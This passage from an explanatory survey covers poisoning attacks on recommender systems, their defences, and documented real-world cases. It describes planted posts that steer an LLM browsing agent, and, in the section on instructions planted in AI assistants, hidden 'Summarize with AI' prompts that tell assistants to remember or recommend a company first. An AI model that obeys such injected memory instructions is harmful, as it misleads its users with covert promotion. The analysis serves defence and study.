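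The attacker reads the profile and plants posts in five stages. The first stage closely matches the profile, and each later stage matches it less but resembles the stage before. If the hundredth-best ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile, the stages might fall from 0.87 to 0.68 in equal steps. A language model writes the posts and adds features that tend to attract agents, such as a sharper opening or a sign of popularity. The attacker publishes all the posts at once and doesn't react to what the agent does.

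There is a limit to how far this can go. Even a planted post identical to everything Ann has liked can only double its similarity to her profile, $\sigma$. If $\sigma_\star$ is the similarity of the weakest ordinary post that still gets in, Xing and colleagues' analysis puts that post's score at $\sigma_\star(1 + \sigma_\star \sigma)$. The planted post keeps its place only if $2\sigma$ is at least as large, which gives

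$$\sigma \ge \frac{\sigma_\star}{2 - \sigma_\star^2}$$

With $\sigma_\star$ at 0.80, the lowest possible value is 0.59.

The experiments tested 50 user profiles one at a time, with 2,000 ordinary posts and 400 rounds of browsing. In each round, the platform picked the 100 highest-scoring posts and showed the agent ten of them at random. The agents ran on six language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. Xing and colleagues report that planted posts came to dominate the feed once an agent had liked some of them. The platform kept selecting planted posts even when they were too dissimilar to the profile to be selected otherwise.

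The formula does produce a feedback loop, but the experiment gives it very favourable conditions. The attacker planted 40 posts in each of five stages, supplying 200 of the platform's 2,200 posts, or 9 percent. The top 100 places also had room for the best 5 percent of the 2,000 ordinary posts. On a platform with two million ordinary posts, those places would have room for only the best 0.005 percent, which would match the profile much more closely. Planted posts would then have to match it more closely too, leaving the attacker less room to lead the agent away.

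The pool also shrinks, because a post leaves it once the agent has liked it and no new ordinary posts arrive. An agent that liked one ordinary post per round would use up a fifth of the ordinary posts in 400 rounds, mostly the best matches, so weaker planted posts would rise in the ranking even without the feedback loop. The simulation leaves out post age and other users' reactions, both of which could bring new competition into the feed.

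One of the measures is also easy to satisfy, because it records the first round in which five of the ten posts come from a particular stage. If a stage kept 20 posts in the top 100, an average feed would contain only two of them, but five would appear by chance about once in 40 rounds. Over 400 rounds, this is almost certain.

The attack is still worth taking seriously because the information it needs is easy to get. Social media biographies are public, whereas UBA, the attack that divides fake profiles among chosen users, needs those users' histories. An agent can also browse for 400 rounds, when a person might stop sooner. It is not yet known whether an agent would follow the trail on a live platform.

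### Which limits loosen

Control over the input helps the attacker most in the visual attack. The seller needs no accounts to shape the training data, the attack takes effect as soon as the service processes her photo, and there are no fake raters for detectors to find. The other attacks still depend on planted material. VENOMREC needs compromised accounts, AlignPoison needs fake histories, and the Like Trap needs a large batch of posts built around one person's profile.

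Public models are also useful for practicing attacks. A shilling attacker has to collect a service's ratings before she can train a surrogate, but anyone can download the public image network that a shop uses to process photos. This advantage shrinks quickly when the attacker doesn't know which components the service uses, as results from the prompt-unknown attack showed.

Competition for places in a recommendation list is as hard as before, and an attack that works on one user may still fail on the next. Disguise is harder in one respect, because the attack can be easier to trace. If the author of a fantasy book doctors its cover, the evidence is on her own product page, under her name, whereas fifty fake accounts would be hard to connect to her.

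## What can defenders do besides finding fake accounts?

An operator who removes suspected fake accounts will also remove some honest users. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this loss inevitable for defences that filter data. The operator can instead limit what any account can do, so that it matters less which ones are fake. The attacker then needs more accounts, time or knowledge to have the same effect. These limits also restrict honest users, because the operator can't exempt them without knowing who they are.

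The simplest step is to choose an algorithm that is harder to manipulate. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) found that common nearest-neighbour methods can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while two classes of algorithm they call linear and asymptotically linear are relatively robust. Newer designs aren't always safer. According to *Trust-GRS*, by Mu, Liu and colleagues, graph neural networks are more vulnerable to fake profiles because of how they combine data from neighbouring users and items.

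### Making accounts earn their influence

In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed the influence limiter, which gives a new account almost no influence and lets it earn more by improving predictions. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, they compare this to a prediction market, which rewards or punishes traders for the changes they make to a shared forecast.

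Whenever account $j$ rates an item, the service records how far that rating moves Ann's predicted rating. If Ann later rates the item herself, the service can tell whether the move made her prediction better or worse. The account's budget for influencing Ann is

$$R_j = \frac{c}{n} + \sum_i \left( \text{error before } j\text{'s rating of } i - \text{error after it} \right)$$

On the next item, the service scales down the account's influence so that it can't raise Ann's error by more than $R_j$. Summed over all items, no account can do more than $c/n$ of net harm, so $n$ fake accounts can do at most $c$, where the operator chooses $c$ and $n$. This bound doesn't depend on how many other raters are honest.

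Suppose $c = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, and the service measures error as the squared difference between the predicted and true ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Each account then starts with a budget of 0.001. Ann's predicted rating for the children's fantasy book is 0.5, and in the worst case her true rating is 0, which makes the error 0.25. One fake account can raise the error to 0.251, which moves the prediction only to 0.501. A hundred together can raise the error to 0.35, which moves the prediction to 0.59.

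But the bound covers net harm, and a seller cares about one item. If a fake account first improves the predictions Ann gets for ten films by 0.02 each, its budget grows to 0.201. It can then raise the book's prediction from 0.5 to 0.67 on its own. Overall, the account has hurt Ann about as much as it has helped her, but the book's author has still promoted her book. This takes her much more work than before, because an account's budget doesn't grow when it repeats what the service already predicts.

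The bound also covers only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker might enter ratings that do no harm now but distort later predictions. Resnick and Sami consider this threat more serious in recommenders than in markets, because the attacker can anticipate how a well-known algorithm will respond. The service needs Ann's own ratings to measure harm, so the method suits a film site better than a shop where most customers never rate anything.

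Honest newcomers start with the same tiny budget. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the total information the limiter discards from each genuine rater, across all the items they rate, is at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$. The bound is logarithmic because an account with more influence can also gain influence faster. If each useful rating doubled the budget, an account would need about 10 ratings to get from 0.001 to 1. Protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a hundred would lower the starting budget to 0.0000001, and the account would then need about 23. That is a small number for someone who rates hundreds of films, but the average user in the Amazon car data has rated about seven products and would not reach a budget of 1 in either case.

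In 2008 they proved that no design can avoid this loss of information. In the worst case, any recommender with the same guarantee must discard information proportional to $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. The service can't tell a knowledgeable rater from a lucky guesser until it has seen many ratings, so it has to limit the influence of both. If the attacker can open unlimited accounts, the service has to ignore everyone. Even a service with a perfect limiter therefore needs account prices or phone checks to keep $n$, the number of accounts an attacker can open, finite.

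*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a related guarantee for communities whose members must decide whether to interact with one another. It limits the damage from each malicious user, and the worst-case loss per user doesn't grow with the size of the community. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. Extending it to ranked lists of items would take further work.

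### Putting the list to a vote

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given part of a model's output. One way to obtain one is to add random noise to the input, but *Robust Recommender System* (2023) points out that this is difficult when the input consists of discrete features. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, leave out random users instead:

1. The service draws a random sample of $s$ users and trains an ordinary recommender on their ratings alone.
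2. It repeats this many times. Each recommender votes for one item for every user in its sample.
3. Ann's top ten are the items with the most votes among the recommenders that included her.

The certificate guarantees that at least $r$ of the items Ann should see will stay on her list if there are at most $e$ fake users. This holds even if the fake users rate any number of items and the attacker knows all the real ratings, the algorithm and its parameters.

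Jia and colleagues mostly used samples of 200 of the 943 users in MovieLens 100K. With five fake users added, about 31 percent of the recommenders that include Ann contain no fakes. If half of these clean recommenders vote for film A, it keeps at least 15 percent of all her votes. To force film A off a list of ten, the attacker would need ten other films with at least 15 percent each. That would take at least 150 percent of the votes, so film A is certain to stay.

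With these settings, PORE can't guarantee a single item against 11 fake users, equal to 1.2 percent of the number of real users. Only 7.5 percent of Ann's recommenders are clean in that case. Even if all of them vote for film A, the attacker may control the other 92.5 percent, enough to give ten other films 9.25 percent each, more than A's 7.5. Most of the attacks on this dataset described earlier used about 50 fake users.

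Recommendations for honest users lose little accuracy. The table shows the share of the top ten recommendations that users liked, according to ratings that the researchers had held back. These tests used larger samples, of 300 and 1,000 users, and the last column applies the same vote-counting argument to those samples.

| Dataset | Base method | One ordinary recommender | PORE | Fake users that end every guarantee |
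|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% | 7 |
| MovieLens 100K | BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% | 7 |
| MovieLens-1M | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% | 14 |
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% | 14 |

The largest loss is 0.7 percentage points, and BPR on MovieLens-1M improved. The main drawback is the computation, since the default settings require 100,000 recommenders, and a large service would need far more. Any guarantee against 1 percent fake users requires samples of no more than about 240 people, however many users the service has. Each recommender votes only on recommendations for the people in its sample, so giving 100 million users 1,000 votes each would take over 400 million recommenders. Models trained on 240 people would also have very little data about a large catalogue.

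PORE protects against attempts to ruin Ann's list, but most attackers want to add something to it. If the certificate covers six of her ten items, the fantasy book could still take one of the other four places. Jia and colleagues leave for future work the problem of finding a limit on how many users can see a target item. Calculating the certificate also requires ratings with no fakes, which an operator may not have.

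PORE's guarantee is still better than one adapted from a method for classifiers. The PORE paper extended an earlier voting method that protects a single label, but on MovieLens 10M the extended method's guarantee fell to zero with one fake user. That method considers each item separately, whereas PORE takes into account that an attacker who wants to remove every item from a recommendation list has to divide her votes.

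Allowing each fake user to rate the entire catalogue also makes the certificate weaker than it needs to be. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) instead certifies recommendations against fake users who each give only a limited number of ratings, ten in its MovieLens test. An operator could enforce such a limit on new accounts, though it would also restrict real customers who want to rate many items soon after joining.

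### Training for the worst small change

Adversarial Personalized Ranking, the 2018 method that moves a recommender's vectors in the most harmful direction, can also make the recommender more robust. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta + \Delta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the worst case counts. In the earlier example, film A scored 0.70 for Ann and film B scored 0.64. Moving both films' vectors by 0.1 can close a gap of up to 0.2, so training tries to push the two scores further apart.

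Adversarial training has little to do with fake users. Fifty fake profiles can move an obscure item's vector much further than $\varepsilon$ while the model is learning. The model treats their clicks as genuine preferences, so adversarial training may even protect the rankings that the attacker wants. Xu, Wu and Lian (2023), in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, consider it a weak defence against poisoning because it is designed for evasion. They instead adjust the model on neighbouring training data just before it makes each user's recommendations. They report no loss of accuracy, but a busy service would have to do this extra work for every visitor.

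APT, a method from 2021, imitates real attacks more closely. According to *Band Together* (2026), it simulates poisoning by adding fake users during training. Real attackers also add fake users, but theirs may not resemble the simulated ones.

Two methods from 2024 also change vectors, but they vary the change by user. *Improving the Shortest Plank* argues that attacks affect only a minority of users, and that one small change for everybody protects those users too little. A larger change for everybody could worsen recommendations for people who were never at risk, so the method concentrates on vulnerable users. PamaCF, from *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, also sets the change user by user.

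*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tested APT and PamaCF against recent attacks on MovieLens-1M. The table shows HR@10 for attacks aimed at all users, with the PCA detector for comparison.

| Victim model | Attack | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | Tang and colleagues' | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.13% | 1.19% |
| BPR | With the worst-case step added | 1.81% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.46% |
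| LightGCN | Tang and colleagues' | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
| LightGCN | With the worst-case step added | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

Across these and eight similar comparisons, APT lowered the hit ratio by an average of 8 percent and PamaCF lowered it by 13 percent. In five of six cases, an attack with the worst-case step did better against PamaCF than the same attack without the step did against an undefended model, so the step helped attackers more than PamaCF hindered them.

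These percentages understate the protection, because some users would have seen a target film anyway. A second test allows a fairer estimate by promoting popular films to the 1,705 women in the data and measuring how much higher the women's hit ratio was than the men's. On BPR, the gap was 1.1 percentage points before any attack and 3.6 after Tang and colleagues' attack with the worst-case step. APT reduced it to 2.8 and PamaCF to 2.3. If the defences don't change the original gap, APT removed about a third of the attack's effect and PamaCF about half. PCA, a much older method, removed over 40 percent.

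Adversarial training seems to work better when it matches the attack. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) studies profile pollution, in which the attacker alters part of a real user's history, and tests it against ADVTrain, a defence built against it. ADVTrain cut the hit ratio of one existing attack by 39 percent on one recommender and 51 percent on another. The hit ratio of the paper's own attack, CREAT, fell less because CREAT keeps its changes small. *Band Together* reports that earlier robustness research on recommenders that use pictures and text had mostly dealt with one or the other. It trains against changes to both, which seems sensible because VENOMREC gained from altering them in coordination.

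### Listening less to suspicious accounts

An operator can also act on suspicion without deleting accounts. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud and gives suspicious users less weight in training.

Defenders can give suspected fake accounts less weight instead of deleting them, which makes an attack more expensive. Suppose ten customers rate an obscure book 2 and ten fake accounts rate it 5, so the average is 3.5. If each fake counts for a fifth of a customer, the average drops to 2.5. Deleting the fakes would lower it to 2.0, but a customer mistaken for a fake would lose all influence instead of four-fifths of it. With down-weighting, the attacker needs 50 accounts instead of ten to restore the 3.5 average, which raises her cost from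 $45 to $224 at the earlier assumed price of $4.48 per surviving account. The method works only as well as defenders can identify fakes.

According to the same survey, a language model's general knowledge should help it recognise unfamiliar kinds of fraud. But an attacker can use that knowledge too, by showing her profiles to a similar model and rewriting those it flags as suspicious.

### When the attacker knows the defence

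Jia and colleagues describe research on defences without proofs as a cat-and-mouse game, in which each defence stops existing attacks until somebody designs a new attack around it. An attacker who computes her profiles can do this by including the defence in her surrogate model. Against down-weighting, she would solve

$$\min_{\hat X}\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_u w_u(\hat X)\, L_u(\theta)$$

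where $L_u$ is the training loss on user $u$'s data and $w_u$ is the weight that the defence gives that user. Her search then favours fake profiles that both promote the target and keep their weight. Against PamaCF or APT, she would train the surrogate with that method. This takes more computing time, and she has to guess which defence the service uses, but she already has to guess its model.

Recent experiments have not tested adversarial training against attacks designed specifically to beat it. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* by default prepares its attacks on an ordinary WRMF surrogate, so its results show how APT and PamaCF perform against an attacker who ignores them. CREAT limits how far its altered histories depart from real ones, which helps against ADVTrain but would also help against many other defences. *IndirectAD*, the attack that needs very few accounts, leaves robust training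 to future work. The measured gains from adversarial training, already small, are therefore probably overestimates.

The guarantees of the influence limiter and PORE hold even against an informed attacker, because their proofs cover every strategy within their assumptions. She would therefore look for harm that the guarantees don't cover. Under the limiter, she would build up credit with Ann and use it on one book. Under PORE, she would leave most of Ann's list alone and compete for the places that aren't guaranteed.

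## What has happened on real platforms?

Nearly all the results so far come from simulations, in which researchers ran both the attack and the recommender. Two teams have attacked services with real customers, and both got items into recommendation lists. Courts, regulators and companies have documented far more fake activity, but none of the cases below includes public proof that the activity changed anyone's recommendations.

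### False entries in one person's history

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) showed that a web page could add false views and searches to a visitor's history on another site. The page makes the visitor's browser send the requests, so the other site attributes them to the visitor. In this attack, called cross-site request forgery, the attacker needs no password and the visitor sees nothing unusual.

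The attack changes only the victim's own input, as in the evasion attack on Ann's profile that Tang and colleagues set aside. It doesn't affect other users' lists, so an attacker who wants to reach a thousand people has to get each of them to visit her page.

Xing and colleagues tried this on YouTube, Google Search and Amazon:

| Service | What they promoted | Accounts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
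| YouTube | Videos from 100 popular channels | New | 100% of channels |
| YouTube | Videos from one modest channel | 22 volunteers' own | 64% |
| Google Search, using recent searches | 2,136 web pages | New | 34% |
| Google Search, using long-term history | 15,979 web pages | New | 6% |
| Amazon | 3,200 bestsellers | New | About 78% |

On YouTube, the attack succeeded when a target video appeared in the suggestions beside whatever the user was watching. Because new accounts had no other history, the target videos took both places that YouTube reserved for personal suggestions. A long history generally gave volunteers' accounts some protection, but one account with almost 3,500 past viewings still showed a target video nearly 80 percent of the time.

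The Google figures count an attack as a success if it moved a page up within the first ten results or into them from below. The attack on recent searches wore off after ten minutes or four further searches, while the attack on long-term history lasted longer. The 6 percent is generous, because the researchers tried 25 sets of search terms for each page and kept the best. When they repeated their successful attacks on ten volunteers' accounts, 97 percent of the short-term ones and 78 percent of the long-term ones still worked.

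The way Amazon chose its home-page suggestions helps explain its result. The shop based them on the products a visitor had viewed most recently and her latest search, so a false search for a product's name brought up that product, as a real search would have. Among randomly chosen products, the attack succeeded less often for the less popular ones. An obscure book has few links to other products that an attacker could exploit.

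To protect real users, Xing and colleagues tested their attacks on new accounts and volunteers' accounts, and they promoted only one channel to the volunteers to limit the inconvenience. They also called their attacks fragile. A service can reject forged requests by requiring each request to carry a token that the service issued, although it can then no longer record what people do on other sites. The success rates therefore apply to three services as they were in 2013.

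### False links in everyone's data

One of the YouTube tests changed data that YouTube used for everybody. To promote their own new channel, Xing and colleagues asked volunteers to watch its two videos one after the other, and YouTube linked the videos after fewer than 70 views of each.

Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, written with Ying Cai in 2017, built a whole attack on such links. Many sites show a list headed "People who viewed this also viewed". The site counts how often people visit two items together, called co-visits, and corrects for how popular each item is. For YouTube, Yang and Gong give the similarity between items $i$ and $j$ as

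$$s_{i,j} = \frac{w_{i,j}}{w_i\, w_j}$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the number of co-visits and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two items' total views. On any one page, $w_i$ is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends on $w_{i,j}/w_j$.

Suppose a bookshop uses this formula, and the last book in the list on the Harry Potter page has 2,000 views, 200 of them co-visits with Harry Potter. Its ratio is 10 percent. The children's fantasy book has 100 views and no co-visits. Twelve fake co-visits raise its views to 112 and its ratio to 12/112, or 10.7 percent, so it replaces the last book in the list. Twelve are enough because the formula favours unpopular items. YouTube limited this effect by excluding videos with too few views.

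Yang and Gong attacked YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn for three weeks from a single computer, after about a week spent estimating how each system worked. On each site they picked 20 items to promote and 20 to demote, and a program opened pairs of pages one after the other. On YouTube the limit was about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 over the three weeks. (The paper doesn't make clear whether that limit applied to each target or to all of them together.)

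On average, each promoted YouTube video entered the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos. Those videos had over 600,000 views between them, but most of them probably came before the attack, so the number of people who saw the promoted video is unknown. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant entered the lists of more than 20 others, and on LinkedIn, a promoted person entered about 15. The attack worked less well on eBay, which hides how often people view an item and gave much more weight to visits from registered users. On Amazon, Yang and Gong had to drop many pages from their results. As soon as a product sold more than a few copies, Amazon replaced this kind of list with one based on purchases, and faking purchases would have meant paying for the goods.

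Because anyone who opened an affected page could see the result, this was a poisoning attack. It was much easier to scale than forging individual users' histories, but the experiment was also harder to contain. Yang and Gong wrote that they knew of no way to get their results without some effect on the real systems. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies, and confirmed that their research was exempt from ethics-board review. To test personal recommendations on YouTube, they used 25 accounts of their own as victims. Their ethics statement covers the risks to the services and to users who saw an odd suggestion, but not the risks to the sellers, restaurants and LinkedIn members whose visibility they tried to reduce.

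### Fake plays and paid reviews

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used automated accounts to play his own songs billions of times between 2017 and 2024. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), accused him of stealing millions of dollars in royalties by inflating play counts on services such as Spotify and Apple Music. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On 6 October, a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), and he has to pay back almost $8.1 million. In March 2024, a Danish court gave another man an 18-month sentence for using bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks, Music Business Worldwide reports.

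These convictions prove that the plays were fake, but they don't show that anyone manipulated a recommender. Services pay royalties by the play, so Smith had no target item. Unlike a push attacker, he spread the plays over hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, because a spike in one song could have alerted the services' fraud detectors. His plays may have entered the data that recommenders learn from, but public accounts of the case describe bots listening to his songs, not people finding them through recommendations.

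The streaming services' defences seem to have monitored individual songs more closely than individual accounts, at least for a time. According to NDTV Profit's *The $8 Million Beat*, Smith ran up to 10,000 accounts at a time, and in April 2023 his songs had 80.9 million plays through YouTube Music family plans, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue. Even if all 10,000 accounts had been on those plans, each would have averaged about 270 songs a day, or over 13 hours of three-minute songs.

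Paid reviews look more like shilling. In the private Facebook groups mentioned earlier, Amazon sellers refunded people who bought their products and left five-star reviews. Each reviewer was a real shopper who added a purchase and a top rating to their history, which is what a push attack needs, and their other activity served as filler. However, a high average rating also persuades shoppers directly, and that alone could explain why sellers pay for it. Enforcement doesn't settle whether paid reviews are attacks on recommenders, because the US Federal Trade Commission's rule against buying and selling fake reviews, in force since October 2024, treats the review itself as the deception and doesn't require proof of an effect on recommendations.

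### TikTok and the Romanian election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. On 17 December the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. TikTok's recommender is central to the case, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. The Commission is examining whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risks of artificial amplification, coordinated manipulation and automated accounts.

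The case was still open on 8 October 2026, when a Commission spokesman discussed it with Romanian journalists. Veridica's *Breaking Fake News* reported that the outcome was still awaited in November. The often-quoted fine of 6 percent of worldwide turnover is the legal maximum, not a proposed penalty.

The best-supported claim is that coordinated accounts existed, because TikTok itself reported them. Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România* describes an April 2025 TikTok report that lists six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians, all removed in 2024. According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), TikTok also reported a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that posted comments to try to promote Georgescu and the AUR party.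 The article dates this to December 2024, after Georgescu's first place, but that may be when TikTok found the network.

Much less is publicly known about what the accounts achieved. Comments can sway readers directly, and a recommender may also use them as a signal to show a video to more people. Dumitrescu reports in *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* that Romanian authorities sent the Commission documents describing massive disinformation campaigns amplified by bots. Lefterescu (2026) writes in *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE* that the Commission claims TikTok allowed someone to manipulate its algorithms in Georgescu's favour. The Commission has not yet reached a decision, so this remains an allegation.

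The Commission is also looking at TikTok's handling of political advertising and paid political content. Paid promotion differs from fake engagement. If a candidate secretly pays a popular account to praise him and real people watch the whole video, the recommender is responding to genuine behaviour, even if the hidden payment breaks the rules.

In separate proceedings, the Commission announced preliminary findings on 6 November 2026 that TikTok's main feed draws people into endless videos on themes such as sadness or body image, according to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026). TikTok rejects the findings. They involve no attacker, since the feed is reacting to its users' own viewing. But one of the suggested remedies, to stop using watch time as a signal for recommendations, would also affect attackers. Bots can easily produce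 watch time, and Yang and Gong's program let each YouTube video play for about three minutes to make the visit more likely to count.

### Instructions planted in AI assistants

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opens an AI assistant with a prompt that contains both the summary request and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The instruction can affect later conversations if the assistant stores it in memory. Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

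Real companies have tried this, but the number of prompts doesn't show how often assistants followed them or whether anyone bought anything as a result.

Microsoft calls the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it differs from the poisoning attacks described so far. The instruction affects only one person's assistant, and the model isn't retrained on it. A single sentence can be enough, whereas a fake profile works only by shifting statistics. The technique most resembles the 2013 attack on personal histories, where visiting a web page also left a false entry in one person's record. Deleting the entry from the assistant's memory should end its influence, while an operator who finds fake profiles has to remove them and retrain the model.

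The attackers also interfere with each other. The 31 companies were spread across 14 industries, so at least one industry had three or more of them, and an assistant can't recommend them all first.

### How the field differs from the laboratory

| | Typical simulation | Real services |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Often under 10,000 users | Amazon had over 75 million product numbers in the list that Xing and colleagues sampled |
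| Fake accounts | 1 to 5 percent of real users | Ten on eBay and five real accounts on LinkedIn in Yang and Gong's tests, up to 10,000 in Smith's fraud |
| When fake data takes effect | After one complete retraining | At once on Amazon's home page in 2013, after 24 to 48 hours in co-visit lists in 2017 |
| Ranking | One model scores every item | Several steps, each with its own rules |
| Defences | None, or a detector known to the researchers | Unknown and changing |
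| Other attackers | None | Unknown number |

Yang and Gong's tests support the earlier point that an attacker on a large service doesn't need a fixed percentage of its users. A few accounts were enough because a co-visit list depends on a small part of the data. Yang and Gong were not trying to reach a large share of all users, so their success is little evidence about attacks with that goal.

Quick retraining can help either the attacker or the platform. It lets an attacker see what works and adjust, as Yang and Gong did every 12 hours, but it also brings in new genuine data that can push the target out again. Most simulations stop after one retraining, so they measure neither effect.

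Ranking in several steps makes an attack harder. YouTube's system, as Yang and Gong describe it, first collected candidates from the lists attached to videos that a user had watched, then chose among them using other information too, such as variety. If fake co-visits make a video a candidate for 20 percent of users, and the system then recommends it to 5 percent of those, it reaches 1 percent of users. An experiment that attacks only one of these steps could report 20 or 5 percent instead. Some positions in a recommendation list may not be open to attack at all. On Yelp, attacks never displaced a few recommended restaurants, and Yang and Gong suspected that the owners had paid for those positions.

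An attacker needs more fake co-visits when others are attacking the same page. Suppose rival authors have already filled the Harry Potter page's list with books like the fantasy author's, each with 100 genuine views and 50 fake co-visits. The last place now has a ratio of 50/150, or 33 percent, so she needs 51 fake co-visits instead of 12. Her rivals can then add more of their own. Simulations with a single attacker therefore probably underestimate how many fake co-visits an attack on a popular page requires, although the genuine books lose their places either way.

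Simulations and tests on live services both suggest that attacks are less effective when a site hides exact view counts. In Yang and Gong's simulations, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the effect of the attack by about 40 percent. On the live services, eBay, which shows no view counts, resisted the attack better than YouTube. The live comparison is only weak confirmation, since eBay also discounted anonymous visits and the two sites differ in many other ways.

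### What outsiders can't measure

To find out whether fake accounts put Georgescu into people's feeds, someone would have to rerun the same recommender on TikTok's records from November 2024 with the fake accounts' activity removed. The difference between the resulting feeds and the original ones would estimate the effect of the attack. The estimate would be too low if real people had watched and liked a video only because the fake accounts brought it to them, since their reactions would still be in the records.

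Outsiders don't have the records, the model, or a full list of the fake accounts. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to TikTok's public data, but that data wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show which videos the feed offered to which users.

The same lack of platform data leaves most quantities in this field unknown to outsiders, including what share of fake accounts survives until a model trains on them, how many attacks fail, and how often detectors remove honest users. Outsiders also don't know whether anyone has used profiles computed on a surrogate model against a live service. None of the documented abuse above appears to have involved such profiles, but this is poor evidence that they are rare. Fifty well-made profiles promoting one book would look like ordinary customers, and even Smith's fraud, which involved billions of plays,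 came to light only after seven years.
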